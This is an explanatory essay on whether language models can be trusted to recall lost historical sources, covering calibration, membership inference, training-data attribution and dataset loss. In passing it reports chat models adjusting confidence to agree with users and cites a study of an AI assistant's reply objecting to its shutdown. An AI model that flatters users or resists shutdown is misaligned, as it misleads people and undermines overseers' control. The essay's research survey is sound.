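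The further training that chatbots go through often damages their calibration. Many of the chat models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were overconfident. Of the three versions of Mistral 7B they compared, one trained to imitate example answers was still fairly well calibrated, but one that was then trained on preferences between answers was not. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that training with rewards based only on correctness also worsens calibration. It proposes training a model so that the spread of its answers matches how often it is right, rather than relying on its stated confidence, which can be unstable.

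A chatbot's reply to "Are you sure?" can be misleading. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. They may also adjust their confidence to agree with the user. It is probably better to start a new conversation and present the claim without revealing where it came from or whether you believe it.

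Even good calibration is an average over a set of questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence. If 75 of them are about well-known subjects and it gets 80% of those right, while it gets only 40% of the 25 obscure ones right, its overall accuracy is

0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70

The model is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, but a historian who asks only about obscure newspapers should expect 40%. *HalluScan* (2026) found that subjects can differ much more than this. In its tests, models hallucinated in 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions and 93% of answers to scientific ones. When answers were ranked by how trustworthy one detector rated them, the top eighth had an average confidence of 0.93, but 36% of them were hallucinated.

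### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can look there for signs of recall. They can train a probe, a small program that uses this activity to predict whether an answer is right. Training it requires questions with known answers, which for a lost source must come from other texts. The probe is then less reliable, because probes tend to get worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, as Farquhar and colleagues found with theirs. A probe trained to detect truth could also reject an accurate account of what the lost weekly printed, if the weekly was wrong.

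How familiar a source is to the model may be easier to detect. Zhong and colleagues used Qwen3-32B's activity just before it began to answer to predict how often a paper had been cited. Their predictions explained about 61% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% for predictions from the title alone. The model made more errors about the papers this method rated as obscure. Before the model writes an answer, a similar measure could warn a historian that the answer will probably be a guess.

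In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for this kind of recognition using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into features that each respond to a particular kind of text. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found some features that respond to names the model can recall facts about and others that respond to names it can't. One of the latter responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men". The same features worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs.

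These features also affected the answers. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the smallest Gemma 2 chat model made it decline to answer almost every question. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about a basketball player who didn't exist. Another feature, which responded to text about uncertain or undisclosed information, predicted wrong answers in an older Gemma model with an AUROC of 0.73.

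*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default when someone asks the model a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer for Michael Batkin, an unknown name. After the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, it named a sport for Batkin.

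A familiar name can have the same effect without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that recognising a name can stop the model from declining, and that it may then confabulate because it has little other information about the person.

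A lost pamphlet by a famous writer could easily produce this kind of error, because the model would recognise the writer but might have retained nothing about the pamphlet. Even a perfect detector of familiar names would not show that a particular claim was right. *HalluSAE* (2026) identifies features linked to more specific mistakes, including swapped numbers and names. These features may eventually be more useful for checking dates and attributions.

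These methods are still limited. Lindsey and colleagues say theirs gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they often had to change the features' activity by large amounts to affect the answers. Most historians also couldn't use them on a commercial chatbot, since the checks require different levels of access:

| Check | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Repeated questions, discrete semantic entropy, separate questions about authors, stated confidence | An ordinary chat interface |
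| Full semantic entropy, token probabilities, P(True) | An interface that provides token probabilities |
| Probes and known-entity features | Open weights, or the developer's help |

For the checks that use a chat interface, the historian should turn off web search and start a new conversation for each attempt. Otherwise the model may repeat a web page or its own earlier answer.

### The same wrong answer every time

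The main objection to all these checks is that a model can be consistently and confidently wrong. It may be remembering an error it learned, such as a mistaken date from a local history, rather than what the newspaper printed. Or it may remember nothing and make up the same answer each time, as GPT-4 did with Hillier and Lieberman.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's answer at temperature zero. In the Qwen and Llama models they tested, larger models made far fewer other errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

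They then measured how well different checks separated wrong answers from right ones. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and two question sets. They tested the probes on the same kind of questions used to train them.

| Check | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
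| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy often did worse than chance at detecting the self-consistent errors. This is almost unavoidable, because an error that never varies gets the best possible score, while some correct answers vary a little and score worse. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with systematic errors. They define confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which excludes an invention that the model repeats every time. The probes did best, but they also got worse on these errors, so a model's internal states may look much the same when it makes such an error as when it remembers correctly.

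Rewording the question can expose some of these errors. In an example from *SAC3* (2023), a model repeatedly answers that 3691 isn't prime but gets it right when the question is phrased differently. Comparing the answers of several models may expose others. However, a changed answer doesn't prove that the model made something up. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to rewording than the base version, so the wording can affect an answer for reasons unrelated to what the model has retained.

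How much a consistent answer is worth depends on how often the model fills gaps consistently. Suppose it recalls the answers to 10 of a historian's 100 questions and gives those answers every time. If it also repeats a single wrong answer to 10% of the other 90 questions, there are nine consistent wrong answers, and the chance that a consistent answer is right is

10 / (10 + 9) = 53%

If it does so for 30% of them, the chance falls to 27%. If it does so for only 2%, the chance is 85%.

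A historian could estimate this rate by inventing newspapers with plausible names and asking the model the same kinds of questions about them. If the model answers consistently about a newspaper that never existed, it can only be filling a gap. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses invented concepts in a similar way and finds that models behave much the same way on these as on rare real ones. This suggests the comparison is fair, but it also means that a model's behaviour may not be enough to tell a rare newspaper from an invented one. The test would not reveal errors the model had learned about the real newspaper.

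## Can the weights show that a text was in the training data?

Training on a rare newspaper may leave a measurable trace in a model's weights, even when the model's answers about it look much like its answers about an invented one. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried it on models that sort records into categories, including hospital discharge records. Researchers call such tests attacks because they can reveal private information, such as whose records a hospital shared. A historian could use one to find out whether a model had trained on a lost source.

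### From loss to likelihood ratios

The simplest test uses the loss, which is the average log-probability of a text's tokens with the sign reversed:

loss = −(1/n) × log P(x₁, …, xₙ)

A lower loss means the model predicts the text better. The test labels a text a member, meaning it was in the training data, if the loss is below some threshold. But any good model has a low loss on a sentence like "The council met on Tuesday evening", so other tests try to account for how predictable a text is.

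One divides the loss by the text's size after compression with a program called zlib. Another, the neighbourhood test, subtracts the average loss on slightly altered versions of the text. A third uses a second model, called a reference model:

score = loss under the tested model − loss under the reference model

Min-K% averages the losses of only the least probable tokens, often the bottom 20%. Suppose two sentences of ten tokens both have an average loss of 1.6. In the first, every token has a loss of 1.6. In the second, eight tokens have a loss of 0.5 and two have a loss of 6, which means the model gave each a probability of about 1 in 400. The Min-K% scores are 1.6 and 6, so the first sentence looks more like training data. A model trained on the second would probably have given those two tokens a higher probability.

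The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, is more thorough. A researcher trains many reference models, about half of them with the text and half without, and fits a normal curve to the losses in each group. The score is

p(loss | trained with the text) / p(loss | trained without it)

where each p is the height of a curve at the tested model's loss. If the averages are 2.9 with the text and 3.0 without it, both curves have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the tested model's loss is 2.85, the ratio is about 2.7.

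### How well the tests work

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that the simpler tests were little better than guessing. They tried five of them on Pythia, a family of models with public training data, comparing texts from that data with similar texts that the developers had held out. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, no test had an AUROC above 0.56 across the whole collection. Only computer code gave scores above 0.6, and the researchers suspect that this was due to how they had filtered the held-out code.

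They offer two explanations. The first is that the models had trained on each text only about once, among a huge number of others, so it left little trace. The second is that the held-out texts overlapped with the training data. In the average held-out medical paper, 41% of the seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in that data.

Earlier studies had reported better results using comparison texts written after the model's training. When Duan and colleagues did this with Wikipedia articles, the reference-model test's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.80, but the test was partly detecting the articles' age. Thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of the newer articles also flagged 7.5–10% of the held-out texts from the original period. If a test detects 20% of the texts that were in the training data, raising its false-positive rate from 1% to 10% lowers the likelihood ratio from 20 to 2.

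In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) asked whether a stronger test would do better. They trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on web text and ran LiRA with 128 reference models at a time. After one pass through a typical amount of data, the highest AUROC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's was 0.553. Repetition made members easier to detect. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

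Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were members and 287 were not. They came from a pool of about 14 million texts, half of which were members, so even these scores had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5. At this threshold, the test found about 0.01% of all members, with a false-positive rate of about 0.004%. The final version of the paper, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, adds that many of LiRA's decisions were so sensitive to randomness in training that they were no better than a coin flip.

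More recent work on larger models has found broadly similar results. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using members and non-members matched by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best average AUROC was 0.68, reached by both the zlib test, one of the oldest, and a test that needs labelled examples. The table compares the AUROC scores from the two studies, with the OLMo 2 scores averaged over four model sizes.

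| Test | Pythia 12B | OLMo 2, first training stage | OLMo 2, all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Loss with zlib | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Reference model | 0.56 | not tested | not tested |

The first training stage is the most relevant to a newspaper, because that is when a model trains on most of its web pages. Scores for later stages are higher mainly because those stages include problems from curated maths datasets, which are much easier to detect. Scores for academic papers were close to chance.

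Membership tests can work well on fine-tuned models, which have had extra training on a small dataset. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a test that examines the tokens a model predicts wrongly. If the model trained on the text, it still tends to give the correct tokens a raised probability. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test identified 66.3% of the training texts for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and 46.7% for Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on news articles, compared with 17.5% and 15.8% for the best earlier method. This would help a historian only if a developer had fine-tuned a model on the lost source.

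### Why a low loss is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better tests would not solve the main problem. To show that a low loss is suspicious, you have to know how often the same model would give the text such a low loss if it were trained on the same data without that text. Finding out would mean retraining the model that way, perhaps many times. Outsiders don't have the training data, and retraining would be prohibitively expensive anyway.

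Measuring the false-positive rate on other texts doesn't establish the rate for the text being tested. Suppose models trained without an article would still give it a low loss half the time, because of chance differences in training, but would always give the comparison articles a high loss. The measured false-positive rate would be zero, but the rate for that article would be 50%. Choosing texts from just before and just after the model's training cutoff avoids most differences in age, but works only for recent texts, and developers' stated cutoffs may be wrong.

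An author could instead compare a model's loss on a published text with its loss on unpublished drafts, but publication affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and might have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still have a lower loss on the "Harry Potter" version, because it would have trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about him.

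Similar texts cause the same problem. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often wrongly flag examples that closely resemble ones in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" because language is so repetitive. A test might suggest that a model had trained on the weekly's report of the mill closure when it had actually trained on a reprint in another newspaper.

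Zhang and colleagues are concerned with evidence for a judge. A historian may accept weaker evidence but still needs a good estimate of the false-positive rate, because that rate is the denominator of the historian's likelihood ratio.

### Marker strings and pooled texts

A publisher can make the false-positive rate known by planning ahead. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a news provider adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Later, someone ranks the real number's loss against the losses of the alternatives. If the model never trained on the number, it is no more likely than any other to rank near the top, so

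false-positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible strings and k is the lowest rank that counts as a detection. If the real number has to be in the top 1%, the false-positive rate is at most 1%, and nobody has to train another model. The string must be random and meaningless, so that other websites have no reason to repeat it. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a page's code, where a crawler would collect it but readers wouldn't notice it. They also accept watermarks, which subtly favour certain words throughout a text, and the extraction of long passages.

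Markers can't help with a newspaper that closed in 1931, but a local news site that might close could start using them now and give a library a list of them. A marker that appears only once might leave no detectable trace, so failing to find it would not show that the article was absent from the training data. Repeating one marker on every page would leave a stronger trace, but it would show only that some of the site was in the training data.

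Another reply is to test many texts together. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership tests work on language models only when they combine evidence from multiple documents. Averaging the documents' scores reduces random variation but keeps the difference between members and non-members. If a test has an AUROC of 0.55 on one document, and the scores are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, averaging the scores of 100 documents raises the AUROC to about 0.90, and averaging 1,000 raises it to above 0.999.

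However, averaging also preserves any other difference between the two groups, such as the age or style of the documents. With enough documents, a small mismatch could look like overwhelming evidence of membership. A historian with several hundred surviving clippings from the weekly could test whether the model had trained on them, but the missing issues might still not have been in the training data.

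### Testing the model's own words

All these tests need a text to score, and when the source is lost, the only text available is often the model's own output. Testing that output is circular because the software picked those words for the high probability the model gave them. Their loss will usually be low whether the model recalled them or made them up.

Suppose the weekly's real sentence would have a loss of 3. A model that has learned nothing about that sentence generates its own version by choosing the most probable token each time, with an average loss of 0.7. Under the loss test, the invented sentence would appear much more likely than the real one to have been in the training data.

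Using a reference model doesn't remove the circularity. On average, a model gives text sampled from it a higher log-probability than any model with different predictions would, so a sentence the tested model invented will tend to look like one it has special knowledge of. A fairer test would compare the answer with the same model's answers about invented newspapers. If the answer's loss is no lower than theirs, it is no evidence that the model trained on the weekly.

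Zhang and colleagues describe a legitimate use for membership tests on a model's own output. Researchers trying to extract training data generate a very large number of texts, use a test to pick out promising ones, and then verify those by other means. The test only saves them work, so they don't need to know its exact false-positive rate. When the source is lost, that verification is usually impossible.

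Testing a person's recollection of the article would avoid the circularity, but small errors in it could make the test miss an article the model had trained on. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with similar ones. At a threshold that flagged 10% of real texts from outside the training data, the loss test flagged less than 3% of these altered texts. A model's own misquotation could easily pass, because its mistakes are words to which it assigns high probability.

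### Better comparisons

The most useful find would be an excerpt that survived independently, such as a sentence someone copied into a private letter. The historian could compare the model's loss on the excerpt with its loss on similar sentences from other weeklies of the period. The historian could also hide the end of the excerpt and measure how closely the model can reconstruct it, a type of test that *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes. If the letter is online, though, the model may have learned the sentence from there.

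One excerpt is unlikely to settle whether the article was in the training data. If the historian initially puts the chance at 20%, a likelihood ratio of 2.5, like that of LiRA's top 1,000 texts, raises it only to 38%. Hayes and colleagues report that longer texts and those with unusual words tend to be easier to detect, so a passage full of local names may be a better choice than a short, routine notice.

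A model trained before the text appeared would also help. If a website published an article in 2024 and later deleted it, a model whose training data ended in 2023 cannot have trained on it. For the 1931 weekly, the model's data would have to end before anyone put a copy online. With several such models, a historian could approximate the "offline" version of LiRA, which uses only models trained without the text. It measures how unusual the tested model's loss on the text would be among theirs. But newer models may be better at predicting any article from 2024, so the historian would have to compare the change in loss between older and newer models with the change for similar articles.

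An older model could also undermine a claim. If it produces the same "quotation" from the 2024 article as the newer model does, the newer model could have produced it without training on the article.

An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, can be an even closer comparison because it shares the final model's design and much of its data. If the loss on an excerpt falls much more between two checkpoints than the loss on similar texts, the model may have trained on the source between them. This test works best on a checkpoint saved soon after the model trained on the source, since Duan and colleagues found that texts are easier to detect when the model has trained on them recently, as did Hayes and colleagues. Few historians could do this with a commercial model. Developers that publish checkpoints sometimes publish the training data too, and searching the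 data is simpler.

Even proof that a model trained on a text would not show that its account of the text is accurate. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that LiRA had correctly identified. For the easiest one, they would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the exact words. Similarly, a model might have trained on the weekly's report of the closure, retained almost nothing of it, and made up the date.

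## Can a claim be traced to the documents it came from?

Training-data attribution starts from the model's answer and looks for the training documents that contributed to it, whereas a membership test needs a text to score. If the training data survive, attribution could lead a historian to a copy of the lost newspaper, or suggest that the model had no source for its answer in the training data.

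*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sources that support a claim from training documents that influenced the output. Suppose a model claims that a weekly newspaper reported a mill's closure in March 1931. A local history that states the same thing supports the claim, even if the model never trained on it. The documents that most influenced the answer might be hundreds of articles about other mills that closed in the Depression.

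A historian mainly wants the document that attests to the claim, which can be dated and compared with other evidence. The documents that influenced the model's output are also useful because they may show whether the model memorized the claim or guessed it.

### Searching for the same words

The simplest approach is to search the training data for the words in the model's answer. Reading trillions of tokens for each search would take too long, so search programs use a suffix array. A suffix is the text from one position to the end, and the array lists all the positions in the alphabetical order of their suffixes. All occurrences of "the mill closed" are therefore next to each other in the array, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has left to search. For 4.6 trillion tokens, that takes about 42 steps.

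Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. It searches 3.2 billion documents in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. No stretch can run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance, judging by their length and how common their words are. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23.
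3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

The program finds the longest match from each starting position with a single search. It looks up all the text from that position to the end of the answer. That full text is almost never in the data, so the program checks the entries on either side of where it would have been. One of them must begin with the longest match.

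The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer, on a machine with 40 TB of fast storage. The matches are often only partly relevant. When GPT-4o rated the documents from 0 to 3 for relevance, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

For most web documents, the tool also gives the original address. A search could therefore find the text of a page that is no longer online.

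Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show what caused the output or whether the output is right. A model could have learned the phrase "closed in March 1931" from documents about many other businesses, and the matching document on the screen may have had no effect on the output. The historian has to read that document to see whether it is about the right mill.

Exact matching also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of seven tokens but did much worse on those longer than 15, because each new name broke up the match. A historian should therefore search for names and dates separately as well as for whole phrases. If nothing in the complete training data connects this mill with a closure in 1931, the model probably inferred the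 date or made it up.

### Estimating a document's influence

The direct way to find out whether a document affected an answer is to retrain the model without it. Nobody can do that for billions of documents, so influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. In the version that Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) use in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the influence of a document z on a quantity f is

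influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and f could be the log-probability of the answer "March 1931". The gradient ∇f(θ) lists how fast f changes as each parameter increases. L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the document, and ∇L(z, θ) is its gradient. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. H, the Hessian, describes how the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the effect of changes that would make the model much worse on the rest of that data. The ᵀ writes the first gradient as a row so that the product is a single number.

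In a model with one parameter, these are all ordinary numbers. If the slope of f is 3, the slope of the document's loss is −0.4 and the curvature is 2, the influence is

−3 × (1/2) × (−0.4) = 0.6

Adding one more copy of the document to a training set of N documents changes f by about the influence divided by N. With 1,000 documents, the log-probability would rise by 0.0006.

For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion billion entries, so it is far too large to invert directly. The formula also assumes that training settles on a single best set of parameters, which rarely happens. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with a more stable matrix that includes an extra term to discourage large changes. They approximate this matrix using EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately and builds each layer's matrix mainly from two much smaller ones.

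"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" uses an approximation that made it possible to study models with up to 52 billion parameters, though only a fraction of the training data could be searched. According to the paper, influence functions have been a poor match for actual retraining. Its estimates instead approximate what would happen if the model adjusted to a training document while staying close to its current state.

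Other methods save computation by compressing the gradients. *TRAK* (2023) replaces each gradient with a much shorter list of random combinations of its entries, and estimates the curvature from these lists. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which reduces each gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to 65,536 numbers. It then scales the compressed gradients to the same length, so that a passage can't rank highly just because its gradient is large. TrackStar could search the model's entire training set of 365 million passages, but the compressed gradients took up 87 TB.

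Results from small tests may not carry over to much larger searches. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TRAK scored 0.401 when it searched for the right sentences among about 300 distractors, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences.

### Influential documents that do not state the fact

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25 on 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. They measured how highly each method ranked passages that stated the fact, using the mean reciprocal rank. This is the average, over all the facts, of 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states the fact, so a method gets 1/2 for a fact if that passage is its second result. To measure influence, they trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer, then averaged this change over the top ten passages.

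| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with an attesting passage in the top ten | Change in probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 points |

Keyword search was therefore much better at finding passages that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that affected the answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for sentences TrackStar chose.

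In one example from Chang and colleagues, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The passage that most influenced the answer was about a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California. They suggest that in such cases the answer may be a guess based on associations between names and nationalities. A historian who concluded that the answer came from a lost obituary would probably be mistaken.

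Larger models can draw on even less obvious material. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages included a scene with a lonely computer called Hal and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

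These methods could still help a historian tell whether a model is recalling or guessing. If the most influential passages for the mill's closing date are all about other mills, the model probably guessed. When a fact's two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 training passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top results stated the fact. When the model's answer was marked wrong, only 7.1% of the top results supported it, and many of those supported an answer that was in fact also correct.

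But even if no document stating the claim appears in the top results, that doesn't prove the model was guessing. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage's measured influence falls to nearly zero if it mentions the answer before the subject. A sentence beginning "In March 1931, the mill" might therefore score badly for the question "When did the mill close?", even if it is exactly what the historian needs. They also found that influence is usually spread over many documents, which makes a single newspaper article less likely to stand out.

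### How the methods do in newer tests

Newer studies have tested these methods where the right documents are known. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from the documents they wrote. They measured the share of the right documents that each method ranked at the top.

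When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK found about 90% of those documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%, while EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25, a keyword search method, did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names. Keyword search would have the same advantage for claims about a mill or newspaper with an unusual name.

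Yu and colleagues identified two reasons for the failures. The methods average over a whole document, though only a few of its words may state the fact. They also give little weight to words the model already predicts well, because the gradient for each token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. At a probability of 99%, this factor is only 0.01, so a fact's source becomes harder to find as the model learns the fact better.

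Removing this factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised one simple method's score from 1% to 100% in one of the harder tests. Across six methods, the average gains were 35 to 72 percentage points. The gains were generally smaller on an older benchmark, where the researchers retrained the model without the top-ranked documents and measured the drop in accuracy. With both changes, removing the documents chosen by the best method reduced accuracy by 46%, up from 30%. Yu and colleagues still advise caution in real-world use.

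In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern from the training data, trained a second model on the rest, and checked that it had not learned that fact or pattern. They then tested whether influence methods pointed to the removed sentences. The top results were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or pattern. The study used small models, but the paper cites an earlier study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared in the top 500 results in only 30–55% of cases.

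Computing time remains a serious obstacle. The main comparison by Yu and colleagues took about 2,400 GPU hours, though it used only small collections of documents. *STRIDE* (2026) describes a faster method for models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, a size at which some older methods were too slow to finish. According to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), no method was best at every task in *DATE-LM*, a 2025 benchmark. I would suggest that a historian with access to the training data start with an ordinary keyword search.

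### Models trained to name their sources

A developer could also train a model to name its sources. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 100,000 short documents about fictitious people. They gave each document an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", and inserted it into the text during training. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to give an identifier after each answer, and tested it on the rest.

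When the model answered a question correctly, its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time, compared with 39.8% when the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers. These results required an identifier after every sentence, which made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders, so a lost article that appeared only once would be harder to trace.

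Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, extended the idea to real documents, using their titles as identifiers. When they simply added the title to the text, only 2.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations were right on questions about scientific papers. They then generated practice questions that trained the model to go from a title to its facts and from facts back to a title. This raised the figure to 32.6%. For documents that the model could not have seen before the experiment, it was 24.4%. The practice material was seven times as long as the original documents.

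GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 93 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers about scientific papers and zero for its citations. It cited sources better on questions based on Wikipedia, where 23% of its citations were right, probably because an article's title is often the name of its subject. Newer models may do better.

Recognising a document is much easier for a language model than citing it. After repeated training on the same labelled texts, one model gave the right title 74.6% of the time when shown the full document, but only 6.0% of the time when given just the question and its own answer. The second result is the relevant one for a historian asking about a lost article, who has no document to show the model.

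Both studies allowed their models to choose only from identifiers in the training data, which prevents a model from inventing a source but not from naming the wrong one. For a lost article, the title would be a useful lead for searching catalogues, but the model would have recalled it from its parameters, like the claim itself, so it would need checking too.

### What survives when the training data are gone

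Text matching and influence methods choose among documents that someone still has. For example, *DataDignity* (2026), a benchmark of invented encyclopedia articles, gives each method the full set of candidates to rank. If the right document is missing, a method can still rank the others and put a wrong one at the top. A model trained to name its sources can do so without the documents, but only if its developer labelled them before they disappeared.

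Even if the training data are gone, other records may survive:

| What survives | What a historian could learn from it |
|---|---|
| A list of titles or web addresses | Whether the developer had collected a particular document |
| A hash of each file | Whether a copy that turns up later is identical to the one in the training data |
| Hashes of short word sequences | Whether a phrase that the model quotes was in the training data |
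| A search index that includes the text | What the documents said |
| Compressed gradients | Which numbered passages had the most estimated influence, but not what they said |
| Part of the training data | What that part said, plus some evidence about the rest |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Identical files have the same hash, and with a good method, different files practically never do. Changing a single comma changes the hash, so a new scan of a newspaper page would not match the hash of an earlier scan.

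Hashes of overlapping word sequences would be far more useful for checking a quotation. If a list of hashes for every ten-word sequence in the lost weekly survived, the historian could hash each ten-word sequence in the model's quotation and look for matches. A program could even recover missing text from nine correct words by trying every possible tenth word until a hash matched, then repeating the process. Developers sometimes hash short sequences to remove duplicates, but they may have little reason to keep the hashes.

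### The deletion of Books1 and Books2

OpenAI's Books1 and Books2 datasets show how training data can disappear and partly return. According to Judge Sidney Stein's order in *In re OpenAI* (February 2026), an employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis in 2018. OpenAI made the two datasets from these books, trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them, and deleted the datasets in mid-2022. When authors later sued for copyright infringement, OpenAI first said that it had deleted the datasets because it no longer used them, then withdrew that statement and said that the reasons were privileged. Stein ruled that OpenAI had not given up its right to keep its lawyers' communications about the deletion private.

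In a March 2024 letter quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, OpenAI's lawyer wrote that the company was still looking for copies of the two datasets and was gathering information about what they had contained, as a possible substitute. OpenAI eventually recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete.

Most of the books presumably survive elsewhere, so the main loss was the record of which ones the models had trained on. A list of titles could restore much of that record, but it would not be enough for a text that survived nowhere else.

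If a book is in the recovered datasets, the models probably trained on it, unless OpenAI recovered a different version from the one it used. A book's absence, like a missing snapshot of a dead link, is weaker evidence if the collection has large gaps. For a book that started with a 50% chance of having been used in training, absence lowers that chance to about 9% if the recovered datasets contain a random 90% of the original books, but only to about 33% if they contain a random half. Stein's order does not give the actual share.

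### Working backwards from the weights

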